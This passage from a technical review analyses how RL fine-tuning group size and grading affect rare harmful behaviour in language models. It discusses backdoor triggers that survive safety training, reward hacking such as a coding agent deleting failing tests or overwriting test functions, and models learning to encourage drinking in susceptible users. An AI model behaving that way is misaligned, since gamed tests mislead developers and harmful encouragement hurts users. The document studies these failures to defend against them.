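The method fits a line through only ten points, so its estimate depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the evaluation set. The tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. They also drew evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so they don't cover users who change their behavior. The method also needs the probability of misbehavior to rise gradually from ordinary prompts to bad ones. A sample of 100 from the concentrated pool has a 37% chance of containing no eliciting prompt, in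 which case every measured probability is zero and there is no tail to extrapolate.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

These forecasts need elicitation probabilities as inputs, and measuring a probability of one in 100,000 by direct sampling would take hundreds of thousands of rollouts per prompt.

Earlier work began with a simpler problem, which Wu and Hilton called low probability estimation. The model always outputs its top-ranked next token, and the task is to estimate how often that token will be a particular one when inputs are drawn from a known distribution. Parulekar and Liu studied this problem for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

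One family of Wu and Hilton's methods searches for inputs that trigger the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias the search introduces. Parulekar and Liu found that for the rarest tokens the search often finds no such inputs, so the estimate is exactly zero. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods uses the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It avoids zero estimates but tends to overestimate, because it recombines parts of different activations as if they were independent.

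Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It repeatedly keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token and varies them, then multiplies together the fractions kept at each step to estimate the token's probability. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, this beat the older activation method in one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it in a two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is arguably preferable in a safety audit. But these tests estimated the probability of single tokens in tiny models, which is very different from estimating the probability of a harmful paragraph.

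To estimate the rate of misbehavior in whole answers, Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, called a *proposal model*, and correct for the difference between the two models. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model directly.

*Logit path extrapolation*, a method from 2026, also starts from a less safe variant, but it samples from mixtures of the two models. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. At each token, the method mixes the logits *L* of the two models:

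$$L_\alpha = \alpha\, L_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{less safe}}$$

Setting α = 1 gives the original model, and α = 0 gives the less safe variant. The procedure for one harmful request is as follows.

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move toward the less safe variant in steps of 0.05, with ten rollouts at each step, until at least half of them comply with the request.
2. Turn around and move back toward the original, now with 13 to 100 rollouts at each step, until a step produces no compliance.
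3. Plot the logarithm of the compliance rate against α, fit a straight line to the points, and extend it to α = 1.

For example, if the mixture complied 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, extending the line to α = 1 would give an estimated rate of one in 100,000 from events no rarer than one in a hundred.

The published test of logit path extrapolation used Qwen 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and a copy without the internal direction that drives refusals. The prompts were harmful requests with which the original model never complied in 100 rollouts. The task was to distinguish those with at least one compliance in 100,000 rollouts from those with none. Logit path extrapolation performed as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many rollouts, and better than importance sampling, the technique that Angell and colleagues use.

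This result concerns sorting prompts into two groups, so it doesn't establish that the estimated rates are accurate. Each rollout also requires running both models, so the saving in computation is closer to 15-fold. No theory guarantees the straight line, and it might not hold for other models or behaviors. The method can also work only if the less safe variant fails in the same way as the original. If the variant rarely shows the original's most likely failure, mixing in more of the variant won't bring that failure out, and the estimate will be too low.

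For RL fine-tuning, a cheap way to sort prompts is still valuable, since it could tell a developer which prompts deserve more rollouts.

### Triggers missing from the prompt pool

If a behavior appears only in response to a trigger, and no training prompt contains that trigger, then no number of rollouts on the training prompts will surface it. The model draws zero rollouts on prompts with the trigger, so the probability of missing the behavior is (1 − *p*)⁰ = 1, whatever the group size and however large *p* is when the trigger is present.

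Research on *backdoors* creates this case deliberately. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained models to behave normally except when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in an image or a particular phrase in a text. In some experiments with language models, the triggered behavior largely survived later safety training that did not include the trigger. Because the behavior was trained in on purpose, these experiments show that it can survive training but not how often it arises by itself.

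Triggers can arise without an attacker planting them. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, an ordinary rewording turned a one-in-millions failure into a common one. If the pool contains only the original wording, 64 rollouts per prompt are hardly better than eight, but a few reworded prompts might expose the problem immediately. New circumstances can also trigger failures. Williams and colleagues warn that conversations from an older model may not elicit failures that depend on a new model's tools or abilities, even if evaluators oversample risky conversations.

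*Estimating tail risk in neural networks* argues for methods that estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior without finding an input that causes it. The activation methods are a step in this direction because they look for internal states that would produce the bad output, without needing the text that leads to those states. But they still need a model of which internal states are likely, and Parulekar and Liu fit theirs to activations from a specified distribution of inputs. Their method could also miss a trigger that puts the network in a state unlike any of those activations.

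## What an update does to behavior that was sampled and behavior that was not

When a rare harmful answer appears in a mixed group and the grader gives it a low score, the update makes that answer less likely. The size of the decrease depends on the algorithm and, in GRPO, on the group size. The update can also raise or lower the probability of answers that were not sampled, for reasons that have little to do with whether they are harmful.

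### The penalty on a lone failure

Take a prompt on which the model nearly always succeeds, and a group of *G* rollouts with one failure (reward 0) and *G* − 1 successes (reward 1). The mean reward is (*G* − 1)/*G* and the standard deviation is √(*G* − 1)/*G*, so GRPO's advantages are

$$A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{G-1}, \qquad A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}$$

These formulas use the population standard deviation, which divides by *G*. The earlier examples used the sample version, which divides by *G* − 1 and gives advantages slightly smaller in magnitude (−2.47 instead of −2.65 for a group of eight). RLOO gives the failure an advantage of −1 at every group size.

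| Group size | GRPO, failure | GRPO, each success | RLOO, failure | RLOO, each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −1 | +0.14 |
| 64 | −7.94 | +0.13 | −1 | +0.016 |

The update averages over the group, so the failure's contribution is its advantage divided by the group size *G*. With GRPO, this contribution is 0.33 in a group of eight and 0.12 in a group of 64. With RLOO, it is 0.125 and 0.016. A single failure therefore moves the model less in a larger group, even though its GRPO advantage is larger.

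GRPO's penalty for a lone failure also doesn't depend on how severe the failure was. If the grader gave the harmful answer −100 instead of 0, the gap between its reward and the others would grow 101-fold, but so would the standard deviation, and the advantage would still be −√(*G* − 1). With RLOO the penalty would be 101 times as large, so a developer can punish severe failures more heavily without sampling more of them.

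According to *GradAlign* (2026), when rewards take more than two values, dividing by the standard deviation can change the direction of the average update as well as its size. In its counterexample, each group has two rollouts, and the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

### The average penalty

Suppose the failure has probability 1/1,000 per rollout. With RLOO, about 0.8% of groups of eight contain it, and a failing rollout has a weight of 1/8 in its group's gradient estimate. About 6.2% of groups of 64 contain it, with a weight of 1/64. Averaged over all groups, the failure's weight is about 1/1,000 in both cases, and the same holds for any group size because RLOO's gradient estimate is unbiased.

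Small groups therefore make RLOO's penalty more irregular but no smaller on average. If the total number of rollouts per step is fixed and *p* is the same on every prompt, even the irregularity hardly depends on group size. This is a problem for the simplest argument for more rollouts per prompt. The average is less informative about a single short run, though, because the penalty may never occur or may come all at once. Real training also limits large updates. The runs in *F-GRPO*, for example, cap the gradient norm, which could reduce a rare, concentrated penalty.

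GRPO behaves differently. Bay and Yearick show that with binary rewards, the update from a group with *k* successes is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the direction that makes successful rollouts more likely and failed ones less likely. The fraction in front of it is its weight, which equals the group's standard deviation. In a group with one failure, the weight is √(*G* − 1)/*G*. When *Gp* is small, a proportion of roughly *Gp* of the groups contain a failure, so the average weight across all groups is about *p*√(*G* − 1), which grows roughly as the square root of the group size.

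The next table gives the exact average of this weight for a prompt that the model rarely fails and for one that it fails half the time. The table omits the bracket, so it compares how strongly the methods weight the two prompts, not how much an update changes a real network.

| Method | Failure rate 1 in 1,000 | Failure rate 1 in 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, any group size | 0.0010 | 0.25 | 250 |
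| GRPO, *G* = 8 | 0.0026 | 0.46 | 176 |
| GRPO, *G* = 64 | 0.0078 | 0.50 | 64 |
| GRPO, limit of very large groups | 0.032 | 0.50 | 16 |

Going from eight to 64 rollouts nearly triples the weight on the rare failure but raises the weight on the other prompt by only 7%. The growth levels off once most groups contain several failures. For a failure rate of 5%, Bay and Yearick find that a group of eight reaches 54% of the limiting value and that reaching 95% takes 69 rollouts. For a rate of one in 1,000, reaching 95% would take thousands of rollouts.

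The difference comes from what each method maximizes. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), plain REINFORCE maximizes the average success probability, while GRPO's objective is close to the arcsine of the square root of that probability. On that scale, going from 99.9% to 100% success raises the objective about 32 times as much as going from 50% to 50.1%, and this weighting produces GRPO's larger penalty. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation, loses the larger penalty because it is RLOO multiplied by a constant, as *Le Critique* (2026) and Bay and Yearick both point out.

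With either method, the average penalty shrinks in proportion to *p* when the failure is rare. This makes suppression slower and slower. In the simplest model, where a single adjustable number sets the failure rate on a prompt, the failure rate after *t* updates is approximately given by

$$\frac{1}{p_t} = \frac{1}{p_0} + ct$$

Here *c* is the learning rate for RLOO and about √(*G* − 1) times the learning rate for GRPO. Reducing *p* from one in 100 to one in 1,000 takes 900/*c* updates, and reducing it by another factor of ten takes 9,000/*c*. Increasing the group size from eight to 64 makes GRPO about three times as fast at every stage, but each tenfold reduction in *p* still takes ten times as many updates as the one before. Zhao and colleagues report a plateau in the probability of bad outputs under standard RL training, although a real network is also subject to other effects.

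### Answers that no rollout gave

The second premise was that training does not make an absent behavior less likely. The easiest way to test it is in a model with no generalization at all, where each possible answer has its own logit *z* and the probabilities π come from the logits through the usual softmax formula. For this case, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, give the standard policy-gradient update. If the model samples answer *v* and it receives advantage *A*, then with learning rate η the logits of *v* and of every other answer *u* change by

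$$\Delta z_v = \eta A\,(1-\pi(v)), \qquad \Delta z_u = -\eta A\,\pi(u)$$

If the model samples a rare answer *v*, the update gives it nearly the full push, since 1 − π(*v*) is close to 1. The push on an answer the model doesn't sample is proportional to that answer's probability, so an answer with probability 0.001 gets a thousandth of the full push.

The advantages in a GRPO or RLOO group add up to zero, so the small pushes on an unsampled answer's logit cancel over the whole group, and the logit does not move. The answer's probability still changes, because all the probabilities must sum to one. The probabilities of all unsampled answers change by the same percentage, falling if the sampled answers gain probability overall and rising if they lose it.

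Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, one ordinary wrong answer and one harmful answer that the model gives with probability 1/1,000. The wrong and harmful answers both get a reward of 0. With GRPO, groups of eight and a learning rate of 0.1, one update has the following effect.

| Starting probability of the correct answer | Group of eight | Change in the probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
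| 60% | 5 correct, 2 wrong, 1 harmful | −3.3% |
| 60% | 5 correct, 3 wrong | −1.1% |
| 40% | 3 correct, 5 wrong | +0.9% |
| 60% | 8 correct | none |

The harmful answer receives feedback only in the first row. In the second and third rows, its probability falls or rises depending on how well the model does on the prompt, and the probability of an unsampled good answer would change by the same percentage.

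Over many updates, this effect can add up. If training raises the correct answer from 60% to 99% by pushing up its logit and pushing down the wrong answer's by equal amounts, the harmful answer falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,900 without appearing in a single rollout. So the second premise is false if taken literally. But this decline requires that the model still have something else to learn on the prompt. If it already succeeds except for the rare harmful answer, then groups without that answer are all correct and the probabilities don't change.

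### BroRL's account of the unsampled answers

The best-known argument for very large groups rests on this drift. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, analyze a single update to a model that chooses one token from a vocabulary. Correct tokens that the model samples get a reward *R*_c, which is at least zero, incorrect ones get *R*_w, which is at most zero, and unsampled tokens count as zero. Their update to the logit of token *j*, whose probability is *p*_j, is

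$$\Delta z_j = \frac{\eta}{G}\,p_j\,(R_j - S_R), \qquad S_R = R_c P_{\text{pos}} + R_w P_{\text{neg}}$$

*P*_pos and *P*_neg are the total probabilities of the correct and incorrect tokens that appeared in the sample, so *S*_R is positive when the sampled correct tokens outweigh the incorrect ones. For an unsampled token, the update reduces to −(η/*G*)*S*_R*p*_j, which is downward when *S*_R is positive and upward when it is negative.

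Liu and colleagues then add up the change in the total probability of all correct tokens. It has three parts. Raising the sampled correct tokens can only help, and so can lowering the sampled incorrect ones. The third part comes from the unsampled tokens and can have either sign:

$$S_R\,\left(Q_{\text{pos}}\,U_{\text{neg}} - Q_{\text{neg}}\,U_{\text{pos}}\right)$$

*Q*_pos and *Q*_neg are the total probabilities of all correct and all incorrect tokens, and each *U* is the sum of the squared probabilities of the unsampled tokens in the corresponding group, correct or incorrect. On average, a token with probability *p* adds *p*²(1 − *p*)^*G* to its group's sum. As *G* grows, these sums shrink and the two helpful parts dominate, which is their argument for using hundreds of rollouts per prompt.

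Increasing the group size helps much less for a rare harmful answer. With *p* = 1/1,000, the expected term falls only from 0.98 millionths at 16 rollouts to 0.60 millionths at 512. Large groups mainly remove the drift of answers with probability above about 1/*G*. Rarer answers keep most of their drift, though it was tiny to begin with. Even when the total probability of correct answers rises, an individual bad answer may not become less likely. F-GRPO notes that when a sampled incorrect answer loses probability, normalization redistributes it to all other answers, including unsampled bad ones.

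The BroRL analysis also rests on strong assumptions. It covers one small step and one token, and it gives each token its own logit, so nothing learned about one token carries over to another. More seriously here, it multiplies the update to a sampled token's logit by that token's probability, whereas the standard rule gives a rare sampled token nearly the full update. The formula therefore greatly understates the direct penalty on a rare harmful answer once a rollout contains it. The drift of unsampled logits also comes partly from the formula, since it disappears when a method subtracts the group's mean reward.

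The training results don't depend on the formula. Liu and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose progress had stalled after 3,000 RL steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. They continued training it two ways, with 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts per step or with 512 rollouts for each of 128 prompts per step.

| Continued training | Rollouts, millions | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
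|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| *G* = 16, 535 steps | 10.4 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| *G* = 512, 107 steps | 11.2 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| *G* = 512, 191 steps | 20.0 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

At a similar number of rollouts, the larger groups did better on all three measures and took less time, because the hardware generated samples almost twice as fast. The gains were small but statistically clear, averaging 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 test problems at equal training time. The runs with 512 rollouts also used fewer prompts and a higher learning rate, so group size was not the only difference. Liu and colleagues tested no group size between 16 and 512, and they measured problem-solving, not misbehavior.

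In real networks, the probabilities of unsampled answers can change much more than these one-step formulas suggest. For example, the rise of 0.68 that F-GRPO measured for rare correct solutions with groups of eight roughly halves the probability of a typical token. Over a hundred tokens, that makes the exact wording nearly 30 orders of magnitude less likely. The model can often reach the same solution in other words, so the probability of the method falls far less. Still, training clearly lowers the probability of outputs that it almost certainly never sampled. Rare harmful answers may well lose probability in the same way as the model concentrates on its most likely outputs, but this effect was not designed to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

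### Generalization from other outputs

A network uses the same weights to produce all its outputs, so a penalty on one output also affects similar outputs and other prompts. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) shows that, to a first approximation, the change in the model's next-token probabilities in any context is a sum over the tokens sampled in that step. Each token's contribution depends on its reward and on a measure of how similar its context is to the context in question.

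Part of that similarity comes from the features, the vectors from which the model's last layer computes its predictions. Tomihari measured the cosine similarity of these vectors between different samples, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. An update on one rollout therefore affects many others.

If no two feature vectors point in opposing directions, this part of the update raises the rewarded token more than any other token in every context. A penalty does the reverse, so in the example of the coding agent that deletes a failing test, it would make the word "delete" less likely everywhere, including where deleting a file is the right thing to do. A second part of the similarity, which depends on how the weights produce the features, can make finer distinctions. Tomihari argues that effective learning depends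 on this second part, but the theory doesn't predict how far a penalty on one kind of misbehavior will spread.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking, adds a penalty to the reward whenever the grader detects a hack. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had learned to hack from examples in an earlier stage of fine-tuning. Raising the penalty in training also reduced hacking on two sets of coding problems outside the training distribution, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

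That substantial generalization supports the idea that catching one instance of a kind of misbehavior can reduce the rest. But much of the hacking remained, and the model had already learned the penalized behavior, which training could penalize repeatedly. The result doesn't show that a few penalties on a one-in-a-thousand behavior would generalize as well.

Ordinary training can lower or raise a misbehavior that it does not target. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on two models that went through ordinary RL on coding tasks that nobody had deliberately made hackable. It measured hacking on coding problems whose tests conflict with the task. On Impossible-SWEbench, hacking fell below its earlier rate in both models, but on Impossible-LiveCodeBench it stayed at 0.5% in one model and rose to 6.4% in the other. Because the direction varied with both the model and the test, a developer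 can't count on behavior absent from the rollouts changing for the better.

### Groups in which every answer is unsafe

GRPO gives zero advantages to a group of eight safe answers and to a group of eight unsafe ones. This does little harm for now when the answers are all safe, because the model already behaves well on that prompt at least most of the time. But when they are all unsafe, the model is mostly misbehaving on that prompt and the update does nothing to discourage it.

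This is common when the training prompts are harmful requests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on such prompts with plain GRPO and found that half of the groups of eight rollouts were entirely unsafe. Safe answers are the rare event on these prompts. More rollouts make one more likely to appear, and a lone safe answer in a group of *G* receives an advantage of +√(*G* − 1). Rewarding safe answers makes them more frequent, which speeds up learning, whereas penalizing a rare failure leaves fewer failures to penalize.

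Chen and colleagues also prove what happens on an all-unsafe prompt if training includes two common extra terms. One is an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, and the other is a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model. When every reachable answer is unsafe and earns the same reward, only these terms act on the prompt, and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

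The two λs are the weights on the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. With equal weights, as in their experiments, α is one half. Two unsafe answers with reference probabilities of 90% and 10% would then move to 75% and 25%. The model stays unsafe but in more varied ways, and in their training runs the unsafe answers did become more diverse.

This result depends on the entropy bonus, which many setups omit. Chen and colleagues also set the bonus's weight to 1.0, a thousand times the value F-GRPO selected when it tried such a bonus, so the effect may be much weaker in other setups.

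One way to get a signal from uniform groups is to stop comparing rollouts with each other. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. In one reasoning run with groups of four, 69% of groups produced no gradient under mean-centering, and accuracy with the fixed advantages was 45.4 points higher than with Dr. GRPO. With groups of eight, the gap shrank to about four points (85.8% against 81.7%). But when every rollout in a group is unsafe, a uniform penalty does not steer the model toward safe answers. Under the update rule in Yao and colleagues, it most boosts the answers that are already most likely, and on such a prompt those are mostly other unsafe answers.

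Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, adds a supervised loss that raises the likelihood of a stored safe answer to each harmful prompt, regardless of what the rollouts contain. It trains only on the 75% of rollout pairs with the largest differences in advantage. For harmless prompts, it uses a reward that includes usefulness and a KL penalty that discourages needless refusals. Training runs for 4,500 steps, each with nine prompts and eight rollouts per prompt.

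The table gives the average safety error in percent, which combines the rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the rate of refusals of harmless requests on a fourth.

| Model | Before training | Plain GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 | 24.94 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 | 15.52 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73 | 24.69 | 16.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10 | 16.12 | 6.27 |

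Unlike most of the experiments on group size, these experiments measure harmful behavior directly, and plain GRPO does poorly, even raising the error of the smallest model. It is less clear how much of Beacon's improvement over GRPO comes from all-unsafe groups. On Qwen3-8B, three other methods designed to restore missing advantages had error rates between 16.09% and 16.54%, no better than GRPO. ThinkSafe, a supervised method and the source of Beacon's safe answers, reached 4.50%. Removing the safe answers from Beacon raised its error from 1.88% to 4.68%, so they helped, but most of the improvement over GRPO remained.

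Filtering the rollouts alone gave 5.16%, which is surprising because a filter cannot create a contrast in a group that has none. The figures for the separate components also need some caution. One combination has a reported average error of 2.36% across four benchmarks, but it wrongly refused 14.40% of harmless requests, which alone would add 3.6 points to that average.

Reference answers work on these prompts because the model rarely produces a safe answer on its own. On a prompt where it behaves well 999 times in 1,000, a safe reference answer would mostly repeat what the rollouts already contain, and the rare failure would remain almost as hard to reach.

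## When the reward favors the misbehavior

Premise 3 was that once a misbehavior appears in the rollouts, training makes it less likely. Whether that holds depends on the grader. The grader can *penalize* the misbehavior by lowering the rollout's score. It can be *blind* to the misbehavior and give the score the rollout would have received without it. Or it can *reward* the misbehavior, usually because the misbehavior produces the sign of success that the grader checks for.

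Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example gets a harder task. Of eight rollouts, one repairs the program, six try and fail, and one leaves the program broken but deletes the failing test. That last rollout has the following advantages under three graders, where GRPO uses the population standard deviation.

| Grader | Reward for the deletion | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
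| Penalizes: runs its own copy of the tests and deducts a point for tampering | −1 | −1.14 | −2.00 |
| Blind: runs its own copy of the tests and ignores tampering | 0 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| Rewards: runs whatever tests remain | 1 | +0.86 | +1.73 |

The blind grader scores the deletion the same as the six honest failures. If that rollout had also repaired the program, the update would have reinforced both the deletion and the repair. The third grader reinforces the deletion as strongly as the real repair. If the group had no real repair, the deletion's GRPO advantage would be +2.65, the same size as the penalty on a lone failure in a group of eight.

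The formula for suppressing a rare failure also reverses. If the misbehavior is the only thing on a prompt that earns a reward, then in the same simple model

$$\frac{1}{p_t} = \frac{1}{p_0} - ct$$

A rewarded misbehavior takes 900/*c* updates to go from one in 1,000 rollouts to one in 100, but only 90/*c* to go from one in 100 to one in ten. Amplification speeds up as the behavior gets more common, unlike suppression, which slows down as a behavior gets rarer.

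### Which rewarded behaviors take over

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments on this kind of growth. In each run, the company asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different arbitrary word. Each run lasted 100 steps, with a batch size of 128.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
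|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Rarer words took longer to spread, though the difference was smaller than the formula predicts. "Midnight" started out five times as common as "copper" but spread only two and a half times as fast. At 0.16%, "Tuesday" should turn up about once every five steps, whereas a word with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each story would have a 99% chance of never appearing in 12,800 stories. Prime Intellect's conclusion that no behavior is too rare for RL to amplify therefore goes too far for a run of this length. RL can neither reinforce nor penalize a behavior that never appears, so small samples do protect against a rewarded misbehavior but fail to catch a penalized one.

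The secret word earned a bonus on top of anything else in the story. A deleted test only brings the agent the reward that an honest repair would also have earned, so the hack competes with honest successes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze this case. Their verifier (an automatic grader) accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. They ask when the hacks' share of accepted answers, *h*, grows. Under exact gradient training, it grows if and only if

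$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Here *s* is the direction in weight space that makes a given kind of answer more likely: hacks (*H*), correct answers (*G*) or rejected answers (*N*). The second term is how much hacks reinforce themselves. It is proportional to their current share, so while hacks are rare it is small and the first term determines the outcome. The first term is positive if the weight changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers.

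In a model with one prompt, one answer of each kind and no generalization, hacks grow relative to correct answers only if they are already more common. Suppose correct answers start at 10% and a fully rewarded hack at one in 1,000. This report's calculation from the same equations has the hack rising to about one in 600 as correct answers reach 50%, then falling to about one in 3,000 as they reach 99%. The hack's reward hardly affects this path because the policy samples the hack so rarely. But if honest attempts never succeed, the hack takes over because no other answer earns the reward.

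Experiments by Moya and colleagues fit this picture. In simulations with a simple policy, correctness fell throughout training when hacks began as half of the accepted answers. It rose and then fell when hacks began at 30%, and kept rising when they began at 10%. Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace strings of digits, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Earlier fine-tuning had deliberately included 30% hacks, so this run shows how a common hack grows but provides little evidence about rare ones.

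Grading errors that nobody planted can behave differently. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks for 400 steps, with groups of eight rollouts. One set of runs used the tasks' original tests, about three each, which consistently accept certain wrong programs, and the other added about a hundred tests per task. With the original tests, wrong programs earned rewards from the first steps, but their share did not grow. The two sets of runs ended 0.2 percentage points apart on held-out tasks. Two other small models gave similar results, and in one of them the share of rewarded errors declined.

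These wrong programs were varied, honest attempts with no common trick to learn. When a grader has a consistent weakness, its errors can become more common during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often a weak grader credited an answer with meeting a criterion when a panel of stronger models disagreed. It reports that this happened for about 39% of newly credited criteria at the first checkpoint and that the rate rose by about 25 points during training, at all three model sizes.

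A grader's overall accuracy can't settle which case applies. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that wrong answers die out if the grader accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and take over if it does the opposite. If the two rates are equal, the rewards carry no information and the model learns nothing. Otherwise, the amount of noise changes the speed of training but not its direction. In training runs on Python tasks with artificial grading errors, the direction reversed at the predicted point. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the same condition, assuming that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. A grader that rejects 99.9% of wrong answers easily meets the condition but could still accept one particular shortcut every time.

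### SimHack and the number of rollouts

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study from Google Research and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, provides the most direct evidence on rollouts per prompt. It covers 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs used 33 training recipes (combinations of settings and prompt order) and produced more than 19.3 million rollouts. Each environment had one of two deliberate loopholes.

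- **Overwrite (305 runs).** The prompt says that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution but does not show the function. The model can write its own version, and a program that passes it earns full reward.
- **Lazy (20 runs).** The prompt contains example tests, and passing those alone earns full reward. A rollout counts as a hack if it passes every example and none of the other tests, as happens when a program simply hard-codes the example outputs.

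In the overwrite runs, the hack label also covers failed attempts and correct programs paired with a test function too weak to be useful. The *onset* of hacking is the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are hacks. Repeated runs of the same recipe can reach onset at very different steps.

SimHack is a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking before a run starts. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At every simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities, calculates group-relative advantages and uses them to update the probabilities, including those of other prompts. It learns the strength of these effects from a few real runs.

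In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset of hacking in the larger model under eight recipes. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and their rank correlation with the actual onsets was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each target recipe did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because five runs are a noisy sample. Both methods had zero error on one recipe with a lower learning rate. Runs without an onset are assigned the final step, so hacking probably never took over in that recipe.

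The initial hacking rate does not determine the onset of hacking, since a model that hacked more before training could take longer to reach it. This is compatible with Prime Intellect's results because only the rewarded word changed there, while here the recipes differed as well. Prompt order had a large effect. Four orderings chosen with the simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones. An easy-first ordering led to an earlier onset than many others. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the hard prompts, where correct answers offer hacking little competition, then come together late in training.

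Second, raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 can make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues plot this effect but don't state how many steps earlier it starts. They attribute it to a greater chance that the model discovers a rare hack, which RL then reinforces.

The larger groups also used more rollouts in total, because each step had 16 prompts whatever the group size. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt raised the total from 256 to 1,024 per step. If a hack has a one-in-1,000 chance per rollout, it is expected to first appear after about four steps with the smaller groups and one step with the larger ones, so discovery alone could explain a difference of only about three steps. For a one-in-100,000 hack, the expected waits are about 390 and 98 steps, a difference that could determine whether hacking takes over at all in a run of a few hundred steps.

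GRPO's weighting might contribute too. On a prompt where honest attempts all fail, the average push toward a rare rewarded hack grows roughly as √(*G* − 1). Going from 16 to 64 rollouts would double the push per step but halve it per rollout. Larger groups could therefore make hacking start after fewer steps but more total rollouts.

The effect plausibly runs in the same direction for any rare behavior that the grader rewards, but the evidence covers two small models, one algorithm and one kind of task with deliberate loopholes. In the eight-recipe test, only one recipe used 32 rollouts and only one used 64.

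### Safety training limits what the model samples

If a model almost never produces a harmful answer, training can seldom reinforce it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) studied this protection in three simulated chat environments. "On-policy" means the model learns only from its own current rollouts. The researchers used GRPO, with five rollouts per prompt, to train 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

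Another language model predicted how satisfied the user would be, and that prediction was the reward. Half of the users wanted something harmful, such as encouragement to drink or agreement with their politics. The main measure was how much more harmful the answers were for these users than for the rest. The table gives the rank correlation between this difference and model size.

| Environment | What the harmful answer does | Correlation of harm with model size |
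|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Encourages an existing problem, such as drinking | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | Encourages a harmful activity that is new to the user | +0.81 |
| Political QA | Agrees with the user's ideology | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the first environment, but the protection came from safety training rather than size. Two seven-billion-parameter base models, which lack such training, became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. In the other two environments, larger models became more harmful. When Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice to present the chatbot as a therapist, the link between size and harm disappeared. Making the user's vulnerability explicit and removing differences in writing style brought the results close to those for Therapy Talk.

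The protection can also fail during training. The four-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no extra harm toward the susceptible users for the first half of training in Therapy Talk, but the extra harm then rose sharply and ended above that of the two smaller Qwen models. Testing the models before training did not reveal which would become harmful. With 100 samples per model and environment, such a test would often miss behaviors that occur in well under 3% of samples.

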